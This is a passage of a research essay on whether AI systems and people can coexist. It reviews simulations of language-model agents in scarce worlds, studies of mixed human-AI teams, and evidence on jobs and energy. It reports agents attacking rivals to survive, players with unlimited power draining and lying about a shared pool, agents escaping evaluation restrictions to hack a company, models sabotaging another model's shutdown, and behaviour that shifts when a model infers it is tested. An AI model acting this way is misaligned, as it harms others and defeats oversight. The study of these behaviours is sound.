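Later work by a team that includes him weakens the support for this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) measured how long the first self-copying program took to appear in *BFF*. The soup went through about 5 million programs on average. Generating strings at random took 29 million if every character was equally likely, but only 94,000 with a well-chosen mix of characters. So interactions between programs were not an especially good way to find self-copying programs.

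The team also blocked steps in which a program joined pieces of code that had not been copied together before. Self-copying programs still arose, but they could no longer take over the soup. In this system, then, combining code mattered most for helping one kind of program take over from the others, which gives little support to the idea that mergers bring peace.

### Two language models and no food

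Most recent experiments use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These agents start with a lot of knowledge about how people compete and share, because they learned from human writing.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language model agents into a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents gather sugar on a grid and die if they run out. They told the agents how to move, eat, reproduce, share energy, and "attack and kill" other agents to take their energy, but didn't give them a goal. When food was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared, though a few models also attacked occasionally.

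The researchers then placed two agents side by side with no food anywhere. Each had 20 units of energy and used at least one per step, so killing the other could only postpone death. The table shows the percentage of trials in which an agent attacked or shared. The last column shows the results when the researchers added one sentence to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game |
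|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have a genuine survival instinct, which they absorbed from human writing. The last column makes this doubtful for GPT-4o, since one sentence about a game should have little effect on an instinct. The model may have been continuing the kind of story its instructions suggested. They also write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are large and never attacked. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

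The effect of that sentence is a problem for the whole method, because every experiment of this kind is a game and a capable model may infer that without being told. It might then behave better than it would outside the test, or it might behave worse on the assumption that nobody can get hurt.

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five small models used energy for every word or piece of a word they generated, with the larger ones using it at a higher rate. They earned energy by answering exam questions. A model that ran out shut down until another model donated some.

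None of the models donated energy when instructed to maximise their own, but one spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations when instructed to maximise the group's total. Most donations went to revive the two largest models, and some donors ran out of energy themselves.

Under the selfish goal, the three smallest models outlasted the others, staying active for all 30 rounds. The two largest lasted 14 and 5 rounds on average because they spent more than they earned. This fits Tilman's rule that the competitor that can survive on the least wins. But when Hansen and colleagues charged every model the same rate, none of them shut down, so the differences in survival came from the prices the researchers had set.

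Scarcity had less effect than one might expect. Halving the number of jobs produced mixed results, and some models even earned more for each unit of energy they spent. In another version, a model could spend 10 units to ruin a job so that nobody could earn from it. Only one model did this, four times in all. This is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage gained the saboteur no energy, whereas a successful attack in Gathering left the attacker with all the apples.

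### The shared lake

In these worlds an agent either finds food or goes without. In a fishery, agents can also destroy the future supply by catching too much now. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built a test of this kind, GovSim, in 2024, and *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its rules. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and each month every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 units, but the lake collapses if fewer than 5 units are left. The game lasts at most 12 months. Other versions use the same numbers for a shared pasture and for a river that several factories use.

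Five agents can each catch 10 units a month indefinitely, because the 50 units left in the lake double to 100. If each takes 12, a fifth more, the lake has 80 units at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents try to take 60 and empty it.

In the 2024 tests, most groups of language models destroyed their resource, and even the best model's groups survived in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Groups did better if the agents could talk to each other, or if their instructions included a reminder of what would happen if everyone took the same amount. The models tested are now more than two years old.

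Agents that learn by trial and error can do much better. *Kant-Q* (2026) reports that these agents sustained the lake's fish stock for all 12 months and caught an average of 113 tons each, close to the sustainable 120, though they did not share the catch equally. An algorithm that learned one action for all the agents gave each of them exactly 120. Copies of the same AI could in principle reason this way, since each can expect the others to do whatever it does.

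In practice, copies of the same model often fail to cooperate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of a model shared a store of electricity that regrew like a fish stock. Each copy had to keep its own supply going. It could reduce its use, contribute to the store or draw from it, but it could not communicate with the others or see what they had taken. The experiment varied only how fast the store regrew.

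GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the store healthy as long as regrowth could match what the group needed. When the group needed 20 per cent more than the fastest possible regrowth, they drained the store in 29 of 30 runs, typically after 14 to 20 of the 24 rounds. The researchers calculated that even with this shortage, the group could have kept the store going by using a little less. Even purely selfish agents would have done so if they had given enough weight to later rounds.

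The agents behaved as if they were impatient, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cannot tell whether they were impatient or had a poor understanding of how the store regrew. More time to think helped Gemini a great deal but did not help GPT or Grok. The three models are smaller or older than the best ones now available, and they were not allowed to communicate, which was the most obvious remedy.

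In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents sharing a lake write their own laws as well as talk. The laws were short computer programs that took effect if a majority voted for them. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and starved once its savings ran out. Rehm tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, with five runs for each.

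In a rich lake, the group lasted and nobody starved in 52.5 per cent of runs without lawmaking and 75 per cent of runs with it. Rehm made six such comparisons, and after a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. In a lake that shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, the figures were zero without laws and 2.5 per cent with them.

Twenty-eight units are exactly enough for four agents, so expelling one early would have saved the rest. The agents recognised this and often proposed it, but they nearly always voted it down. Bills whose preview named the agent to be expelled passed 1.6 per cent of the time. Rehm then showed voters different versions of one expulsion law. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. In a related test, adding one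 sentence could raise an agent's approval of its own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent.

Two changes each raised the success rate in the shrinking lake to 27.5 per cent. One was to let the models reason at length, and every group that succeeded this way did so by expelling members. The other was to give the group a reserve of 100 units at the start, enough to cover the shortfall of at most seven units a round for all 12 rounds. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the reserve kept all five members. The same shortage thus led to expulsions or sharing, depending on whether the group had savings.

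### A player who can take everything

All the agents at these lakes had equal rights, which is unlikely to be true of people and a much more capable AI. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, kept the shared pool but gave the agents unequal rights. Four agents, all copies of one model, draw from a pool of $120 that doubles after each round. Taking $3 earns the taker $1 but costs every player, including the taker, 75 cents, because they all receive a share of what is left. The taker therefore gains 25 cents overall, while the group loses $2.

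In one version all four choose at the same time. In another, one is a "boss" who has the same $30 limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a "king" also chooses last but may take everything. The table shows, for six of the eleven models Borah tested, the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | All equal | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
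| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from only five runs, but the overall pattern is clear. The pool starts at the same size and regrows by the same rule in every column, so the difference comes from power, not scarcity. GPT-5 preserved the pool when a limit applied to everyone and destroyed it when one player, the king, had no limit. The results were worse still when the king could also lie to the others about how much was left.

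The kings did not profit from this. GPT-5's groups earned about $925 in total when all four players were equal, or $231 each. With a king, the whole group earned about $185, so the king would have earned less than an equal player even if it had received every dollar. In these runs the stronger side ruined itself as well as the weaker, whereas under the Highlander assumption it should have outlived the weaker.

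Borah's kings were no more intelligent than their peasants, since the same model played both. Their power came from a rule the designer wrote. A more capable AI outside a simulation would have to acquire such power, and people could try to stop it. But an AI that planned better than these models might exploit the weaker players without destroying the pool.

Agents in these games also had no way to increase the supply. They could not dig a second lake or build a power station, although people often end shortages that way. The games included no humans, so the results bear more directly on competition among AI systems than between AI and humanity.

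### Whether copies help each other

Copies of a model could avoid such failures by treating each other's tasks as their own. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in 2026 that current models do not do this. His main example comes from outside the game worlds. In May 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their restrictions and worked together to hack another company. Goedecke quotes one agent's private reasoning, which begins "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit". The agent then considers that helping might still be worthwhile, because the group could find a method that everyone could use.

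Goedecke reads this as bargaining, because the agent looked for a benefit to its own task before it helped. The agents also began to suspect an impostor among them, because anyone could post on their shared message board. Goedecke therefore expects many quarrelling AI systems in future, since any data centre that can train a model can also run thousands of copies of it at once. Copies that fully identified with each other would avoid the quarrels, but an outsider could manipulate them by posing as another copy.

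A line from one agent's reasoning is weak evidence about models in general, and some other evidence points the other way. Rehm cites research in which models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model, although they had nothing to lose by doing so. Giving up one's own task to help a copy is different, and the fishery agents mostly refused to make that kind of sacrifice. Seven of Rehm's eight models were more willing to approve an expulsion rule they had written if it turned out to remove another agent than if it removed them. One of them, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own bill 85 per cent of the time when the bill expelled another agent and 3 per cent when it expelled Qwen itself.

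## Experiments on mixed groups: when different minds do better together

The agents at the shared lakes affected each other mainly by taking fish or leaving them. Minds can also be useful to each other because they make different mistakes, which might give a powerful AI a practical reason to keep weaker minds around. This argument combines three claims:

1. A group of different minds can perform better than its best member.
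2. Weaker members still add something when the gap in ability is large.
3. Weaker members keep a share of what the group gains.

There is plenty of experimental evidence on whether mixed groups perform better, some on groups whose members differ greatly in ability, and almost none on which members get the benefits.

### How mistakes cancel

Suppose two people guess a number whose true value is 100. One guesses 90 and the other 120, so their squared errors are 100 and 400, or 250 on average. Their average guess is 105. Each guess is 15 away from it, so the spread, meaning the average squared distance from the group's guess, is 225. The group's own squared error is 25, which is exactly 250 − 225. The same relation holds for any set of guesses:

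group's squared error = members' average squared error − spread of their guesses

The social scientist Scott Page calls this the diversity prediction theorem. It is pure algebra, so it applies equally to people, machines and mixtures of the two. Here are four pairs of guesses, again with a true value of 100:

| Guesses | Average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error | Better member's squared error |
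|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 120 | 250 | 225 | 25 | 100 |
| 110 and 120 | 250 | 25 | 225 | 100 |
| 60 and 120 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 400 |
| 99 and 120 | 200.5 | 110.25 | 90.25 | 1 |

The members in the second row are as accurate as those in the first, but both guess too high, so their errors barely cancel. The third row has the most spread, but its group does worse than the first row's because the extra spread came from a worse guess. The identity guarantees only that a group does at least as well as its average member. In the last row, one member is nearly perfect and far more accurate than the group.

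The group in the last row could give the better member more weight. Suppose two forecasters are equally likely to guess too high or too low, and one typically misses by ten times as much as the other. If their errors are independent, the weaker forecaster should get about 1 per cent of the weight, which cuts the squared error by about 1 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the weaker one should get no weight. In general, the weaker forecaster should get positive weight only if the correlation is smaller than the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. Chesson's condition for coexistence has the same form, in that a wider gap in ability requires less overlap.

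Correlation also limits what large groups can achieve. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard formula from survey statistics, in which N members whose errors have correlation ρ are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent members. With a correlation of 0.5, thirty members are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than 2.

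### Whether diversity beats ability

The identity covers guesses that a group can average. Many problems instead require searching for a good solution, such as a better engine design. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals at this kind of work. *The Logic of Diversity* explains that each solver starts where the last one got stuck.

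In their simulation, 2,000 points lie in a circle, each with a random value, and the solvers look for the highest. A solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. A solver with the list 3, 7, 12 checks the point three steps ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then tries seven steps, then twelve, and repeats the list until none of the three leads to a higher value. There are 6,840 possible solvers. Ten chosen at random did better as a team than the ten with the best individual scores, because the best ones tended to get stuck in the same places.

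Hong and Page also proved that a large enough random group of solvers beats an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger pool. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes fails, that at least one solver can improve on each point except the best one, and that one solver is better than all the others.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in the theorem and argued that the corrected version is trivial. If a pool of 10,000 solvers contains six kinds, fifty picked at random will almost certainly include all six, and the theorem's assumptions already guarantee that all six together succeed. The best fifty will almost certainly be copies of the single best solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to hiring, because an employer cannot choose from thousands of clones of each applicant.

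Thompson reproduced the simulation but disputed that diversity explained the random teams' success. If it did, the most diverse teams should have done best, but they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Thompson instead credited randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

Later critics also found the models inadequate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to make what it presents as a fairer comparison, and derives the opposite theorem, that ability beats diversity. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does.

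Thompson's objection about clones is weaker for AI than for people, because a company can run fifty copies of its best model. The more doubtful assumption for AI is that whenever one solver is stuck, another can make progress, which is false if all the solvers have the same blind spots.

### Different models, same mistakes

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

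Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This could change with newer models, but if it continues, the AI systems that are best at checking each other's work will also be the most likely to miss the same errors.

*Which Models Work Well Together?* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among eleven small models. The strongest models tended to make similar mistakes, while some slightly weaker ones made more unusual mistakes. The researchers built teams of three and combined their answers with weights learned from earlier questions. Across seven tests, the best single model, using a majority vote over three attempts, averaged 71.9 per cent correct. Teams chosen for accuracy alone averaged 74.7 per cent, and teams chosen for different errors as well averaged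 75.5 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from combining several good models, and a smaller part came from choosing models with different errors.

Adding copies of one model helps much less than adding different agents. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two agents with different models, instructions or tools could match or beat sixteen identical ones. The experiments used small models, and one of the main comparisons was between a mixed team and the average single model, which is easier to beat than the best one.

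Discussion can remove the differences that make a team useful. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to thirty copies of a small model answer questions, read each other's answers and revise their own. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty copies gave barely more variety than one, but the copies had already agreed almost completely before the discussion. The effect of discussion was clearer on arithmetic problems, where copies that revised alone produced the equivalent of about six independent answers and copies that debated produced fewer than two. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the limit on variety.

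#### Finding the member who is right

A mixed team also needs a way to identify its best answer. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested systems in which a model blends several answers into one. Blending answers from copies of the best model for each task usually worked better than blending answers from different models. Mixed teams did better only when their members were about equally good or had different specialities, and then by less than half a percentage point.

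Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, compared blending a team's answers with choosing one of them. On 42 tasks, a mixed team whose judges picked one answer had a win rate of 81 per cent against a single strong model. The win rate was 51 per cent for a team of copies and 18 per cent for a mixed team that blended its answers. When separate judges repeated the evaluation, the effects were in the same direction but 53 to 67 per cent smaller.

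Their model shows how good the judge has to be. Suppose the best single model's answers average 80 points. A mixed team's answers average 70, but the best answer in each set averages 90. A judge picking at random would therefore score 70 and a perfect judge 90, so the judge must close half of that gap for the team to match the best single model. If weaker members pull the team's average down to 60 without changing the best answers, the judge must close two-thirds of the gap.

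Teams often can't do this for themselves. Pappu, El and colleagues (*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, 2026) put four different models in a group, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each test.

| Test | Team | Team told who was strongest on each question | Best single model | At least one member right |
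|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Very hard expert questions | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Without help, the teams did worse than their best member on all five tests. When the researchers told the teams which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five. The members had enough knowledge between them to do better, but the teams could not identify which member's answer to use. Nobody could give them that hint in practice, because the researchers derived it from the models' results on the same questions.

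In separate ranking exercises, one member of each team had the expert information, but the others tended to propose a compromise even when they knew who the expert was. Larger teams diluted the expert's view more. The tendency to compromise also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

### People working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of human–AI pairs, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That second difference was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by statistical convention.

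The result depended on the task. The combination did 0.27 standard deviations worse when people chose between fixed options, and 0.19 better when they created something, such as a text or an image. However, only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and the gain could be due to chance.

It depended even more on which side was stronger. When people were better than the AI, working together gained 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was better, it lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two of the tasks in the review used AI systems of equal accuracy:

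| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain why the bird-watchers gained from the AI's advice and the review-readers wasted some of it.

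Most of these experiments used AI systems much weaker than today's. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial with GPT-4, in which doctors using the model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors using it left most of its ability unused.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) identifies two conditions that must hold for a person and an AI to decide better together than either does alone, assuming the final decision always follows any judgement they share. The AI must usually be wrong when the person overrules it, and the person must usually have been wrong when they defer to the AI.

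Campagner and colleagues checked this against seven medical studies, some of which used simulated AI. In three of them, the combination of doctors and AI did better than either alone, and the doctors on their own were slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the combination did worse than the AI alone. They call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it.

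In a study of knee scans, radiologists lost accuracy far more often by ignoring good advice from an AI than by deferring to bad advice. The radiologists were wrong and the AI was right 284 times, and the radiologists kept their wrong answer in 238 of those cases. They gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times.

Some recent trials found clear gains. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with a language model's advice outperformed the better of the two working alone, human or model, by about 10 per cent. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined several doctors with several AI models did best, because doctors and models made systematically different errors. By contrast, *The Strategic Foresight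 of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament to forecast the success of new ventures, in which averaging the best human's forecasts with the best model's did not improve on the model alone.

### When the gap becomes large

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on combining people with a much stronger AI. The study gave questions on science, factual knowledge, long texts and deception to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people without special expertise. The AI got 68.9 per cent right, while majority votes among the people got 49.9 per cent. When the researchers used both sides' confidence to choose whose answer to accept on each question, the combination got 69.3 per cent right, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

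People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even a perfect referee could not have added more than that to the AI's score. The actual referee did much worse because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers didn't solve this, because it helped them considerably on questions the AI had got right but not reliably on those it had got wrong.

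As the AI improves, people have less room to raise the score. On one set of factual questions, GPT-5-mini got 98.3 per cent right and people 81.7 per cent. Xu and colleagues left this set out of their combined tests because a perfect helper could have added only 1.7 points.

A weak member can still be useful if someone can recognise its occasional good answers. In a test they had not planned in advance, Maryanskyy and colleagues found that adding a cheaper, much weaker model to a strong mixed team seemed to improve the results and reduce the cost. People may contribute most in tasks these experiments don't test, such as deciding what is worth doing or telling an AI what they want. Those tasks have no answer key, so accuracy scores can't measure how much human input is worth there.

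The similarity of the best AI models could also make people more valuable, because human errors may differ from those of any model. In the deception tests, people caught some manipulation that the AI missed, while the AI caught more technical threats. But an AI developer that wanted different errors could train an unusual model, which might cost less than employing people. The evidence that variety helps therefore doesn't yet show that people will remain the best source of it.

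### Who keeps the gain

These experiments measure how well a group performs, not how its members divide the benefit. In Xu and colleagues' study, the researchers set the participants' pay and the AI received nothing. Outside such experiments, nearly all the benefit can go to one side, as it can with gains from trade. The Hadza, for example, benefit from honeyguides but still burn the wax that the birds would eat.

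A self-interested partner would pay a helper no more than the value the helper adds, and may pay much less. If a human check prevents $100 of mistakes, an AI's owner would pay up to $100 for it. But if a thousand equally good checkers compete for the job, the price may fall to whatever the most desperate of them will accept.

An AI that needed human judgement might not need many humans either. If people's errors had a correlation of 0.2, a thousand people together would be about as accurate as five independent judges, and eight billion would be only very slightly more accurate. An AI that valued human opinions only for their accuracy could therefore get almost all the benefit from a small panel.

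## People and AI systems today: what they compete for and what people believe

Researchers chose the members of those mixed groups and set their tasks. Outside the laboratory, people already share an economy with AI systems from several rival companies. That economy shows where human and AI needs overlap now and who decides who gets what, but it can't show how independent artificial minds would behave.

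### Why several AI models coexist

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Chinese companies such as Alibaba all have AI models in wide use. This is surprising if we consider only resources, because the models run on similar chips and do similar work.

Investors keep some companies going. Suppose one company can do a certain job for $1.00 and another needs $1.20. If customers cared only about price, the second company would lose them all. But if its investors cover the extra 20 cents, it can match its rival's price for as long as they are willing to pay. The losing species in Gause's experiments had no such outside support.

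Customers also want a choice of models. One model may write better code while another is cheaper for simple questions, and many businesses like to have a second supplier in case the first one fails or raises its prices. This demand helps smaller suppliers most, much as frequency dependence protects rare species. A second model is less useful for catching the first one's mistakes, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

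National policy divides the market further. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and China supports its own chipmakers and AI developers. Neither government wants to depend on the other's models, so developers in each country have customers that foreign rivals can't easily win. Hardin's principle applies only to competitors in the same territory, and these policies partly separate the American and Chinese markets.

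None of this is strong evidence about a world of independent AI agents, because today's models do not own their chips, look for investors or decide whether to sabotage a competitor. Their coexistence, like that of car brands, is not evidence that they are peaceful. If AI agents controlled their own money and computing power, the investors, customers and governments that now keep weaker models in business might no longer be able to do so.

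The record is also too short to show whether the rivals' coexistence is stable, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. The companies have lasted so far, but each keeps retiring its own older models. A developer that decides its chips are worth more elsewhere can withdraw a model within months of releasing the successor, even if a few loyal users remain.

### Electricity, water and land

AI systems and people both use electricity, but AI still uses only a small share. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It expected this to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

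The share can be much larger locally. In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, more than all urban homes, according to the Central Statistics Office. The country's grid operator had already largely stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin. On a grid like that, a new data centre and a new housing estate can compete directly for a connection.

Water follows the same pattern. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres in the United States directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, mostly for cooling. That is less than half of what the country's public water systems supply in a day. The power stations that served the data centres consumed about 12 times as much water as the data centres did directly. Even if the national total is small, a data centre can worsen shortages in a dry town that depends on the same wells.

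AI needs land mostly for generating power. Data centres that use 945 terawatt-hours a year would draw about 108 gigawatts on average. A solar panel at a good site receives an average of about 200 watts per square metre and turns perhaps a fifth of that into electricity, so powering the data centres from sunlight would take about 2,700 square kilometres of panels. This is slightly more than the area of Luxembourg and less than a fiftieth of 1 per cent of the world's cropland. Gaps between the panels would multiply the area a few times, but it would still be far less than 1 per cent of cropland.

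AI is not currently displacing people by taking their food or water, but growth could change that. If data centres' electricity use kept rising at the rate the agency expected up to 2030, it would equal the whole world's 2024 supply in the mid-2050s. This is not a forecast, because growth rates change and supply will grow too, but it shows how quickly a small overlap between what people and AI use could become a large one.

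### Paid work

The clearest signs of competition are in office work. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to *1m+ missing jobs*, an Axios article on the report (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5 per cent) fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Since April 2023 the number of these jobs has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million.

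Employers hired fewer workers rather than laying people off. The researchers caution that AI may not be the whole explanation, because interest rates rose and companies had hired unusually heavily during the pandemic. The timing supports their caution, since the decline began about five months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do far less office work than it can now.

Comparing industries is more informative. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, that share hardly changed. One would expect this if AI were taking over routine tasks that beginners used to do, although some of these industries, such as software, also hired the most during the pandemic.

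New graduates have done worse than these totals suggest. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that for people whose degrees lead to the work most exposed to AI, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Those who moved still found work, but they were pushed into a worse niche, much as Winterhalder expected of a hominin that met a competitor.

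The number of jobs isn't fixed, so AI can take over work without reducing the total number of jobs for people. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They also estimate that about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to change jobs. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70 per cent of the shrinking employment is in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, while about 60 per cent of the growing employment is in the better-paid two-fifths. Most of the growing jobs require credentials.

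The economy can therefore gain while a particular office clerk suffers a lasting loss. The estimate also covers only ten years and depends on how fast companies adopt AI. It does not show whether wages could hold up once AI can do every job.

### Who is competing with whom

An AI system that takes over an accountant's work doesn't receive the accountant's salary. The money goes to the company that owns the AI, to the accountant's former employer, or to customers through lower prices. Similarly, when a data centre gets a grid connection that a housing developer wanted, one company has outbid another under a regulator's rules. The AI running in the data centre didn't request the power and has no use for any surplus.

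Today's contests are therefore between groups of people, such as investors and employees, technology companies and householders, or experienced workers and beginners. People can change the result by changing the rules. Irwin and Brown mention a proposal by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions.

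People make these decisions, which is reassuring about the motives of today's AI but less so about the results. Gorillas would have lost just as much forest if the bulldozers had chosen the route themselves. People who lose their income to a company's AI can be just as poor as people who lose it to an AI acting on its own. But unlike the horses that tractors replaced, they can still vote, strike or sue.

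### Seeing a contest where there is none

Many people nevertheless see the rivalry as one between humans and machines. This may be because people tend to see competition even where there is enough for everyone. In *Zero-sum bias* (2010), the psychologist Daniel Meegan tested this tendency with university grades.

The students Meegan studied, at the University of Guelph in Canada, are graded against a fixed standard, so they can all get an A if they all do excellent work. He asked 556 of them to imagine a course in which 19 of 20 students had already given a presentation, showed them the 19 grades, and asked what grade the last student would probably get. Half saw mostly high grades, and half saw grades spread evenly around the middle.

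If the first 19 students got high grades, the marker is probably lenient, and the last student is more likely to get one too. But many students in the study reasoned as if the high grades had run out. The paper's statistics imply that 24 per cent of those who saw mostly high grades predicted a D or an F, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw an even spread.

In a second experiment, with 308 students, those who saw mostly low grades were more likely to predict another low one. Fifteen per cent of them chose a D or an F, compared with 4 per cent in the other group. If they had simply believed that grades even out, they would have predicted a high grade. The bias appears when people see others gain, which they take as a possible loss for themselves, but not when they see others lose.

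Meegan showed 368 students mostly high grades and reminded half of them that the university does not ration good marks. Of those reminded, 8 per cent predicted a D or an F, compared with 22 per cent of the others.

Meegan suggests that the habit may have evolved in small groups where food, mates and high status were limited, so one person's gain was often another's loss. He adds that his experiments can't establish this, and that students might have learned to compete from a culture with too few good careers. The effect was far from universal, since half of the students who saw mostly high grades in the first experiment still predicted an A or a B.

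People sometimes act as if they were in a contest when they don't have to be. Meegan describes experiments from 1978 in which participants chose how much money a member of their own group and a member of another group would receive. They favoured choices that put their own member furthest ahead, even if that member got less money. Being ahead, like the dominance Altman wrote about, is zero-sum. This may be part of the appeal of the Highlander assumption, since many people want humans to stay ahead as well as survive.

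When people treat a situation in which everyone could gain as a contest, they can also turn it into one. *Zero sum mindset and its discontents* (2021) points out that aggression may be sensible in a zero-sum situation but leaves everyone worse off in others. One example is Salib and Goldstein's model, in which humans and AI may attack because each expects the other to.

### Who thinks in zero-sum terms

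Some people are much more inclined than others to believe that one side's gains tend to come at the other's expense. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed about 20,400 US residents on whether this is true in four cases: citizens and non-citizens, countries that trade, ethnic groups, and rich and poor. People who answered yes in one case tended to answer yes in the others, so the researchers combined the answers into a single score.

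The score is not a simple measure of left or right. People with high scores lean somewhat towards the Democratic Party and support more redistribution, but they also want tighter limits on immigration. It is related to family history as far back as great-grandparents:

- People whose families had moved up in income were less zero-sum.
- So were immigrants and, to a lesser degree, the children and grandchildren of immigrants.
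- Black respondents were the most zero-sum racial group on average, and those with enslaved ancestors were more so than other Black respondents.
- People who grew up in counties that had more slavery in 1860 were also more zero-sum.

In data from 72 countries, people who lived through faster economic growth in their first 20 years were also less zero-sum in their thinking as adults. These are correlations, but they suggest that people learn zero-sum thinking partly from experience. Slavery did make some people rich at other people's expense, so families who remembered slavery had learned something true. Zero-sum thinking is a mistake only when people apply it to situations that aren't zero-sum.

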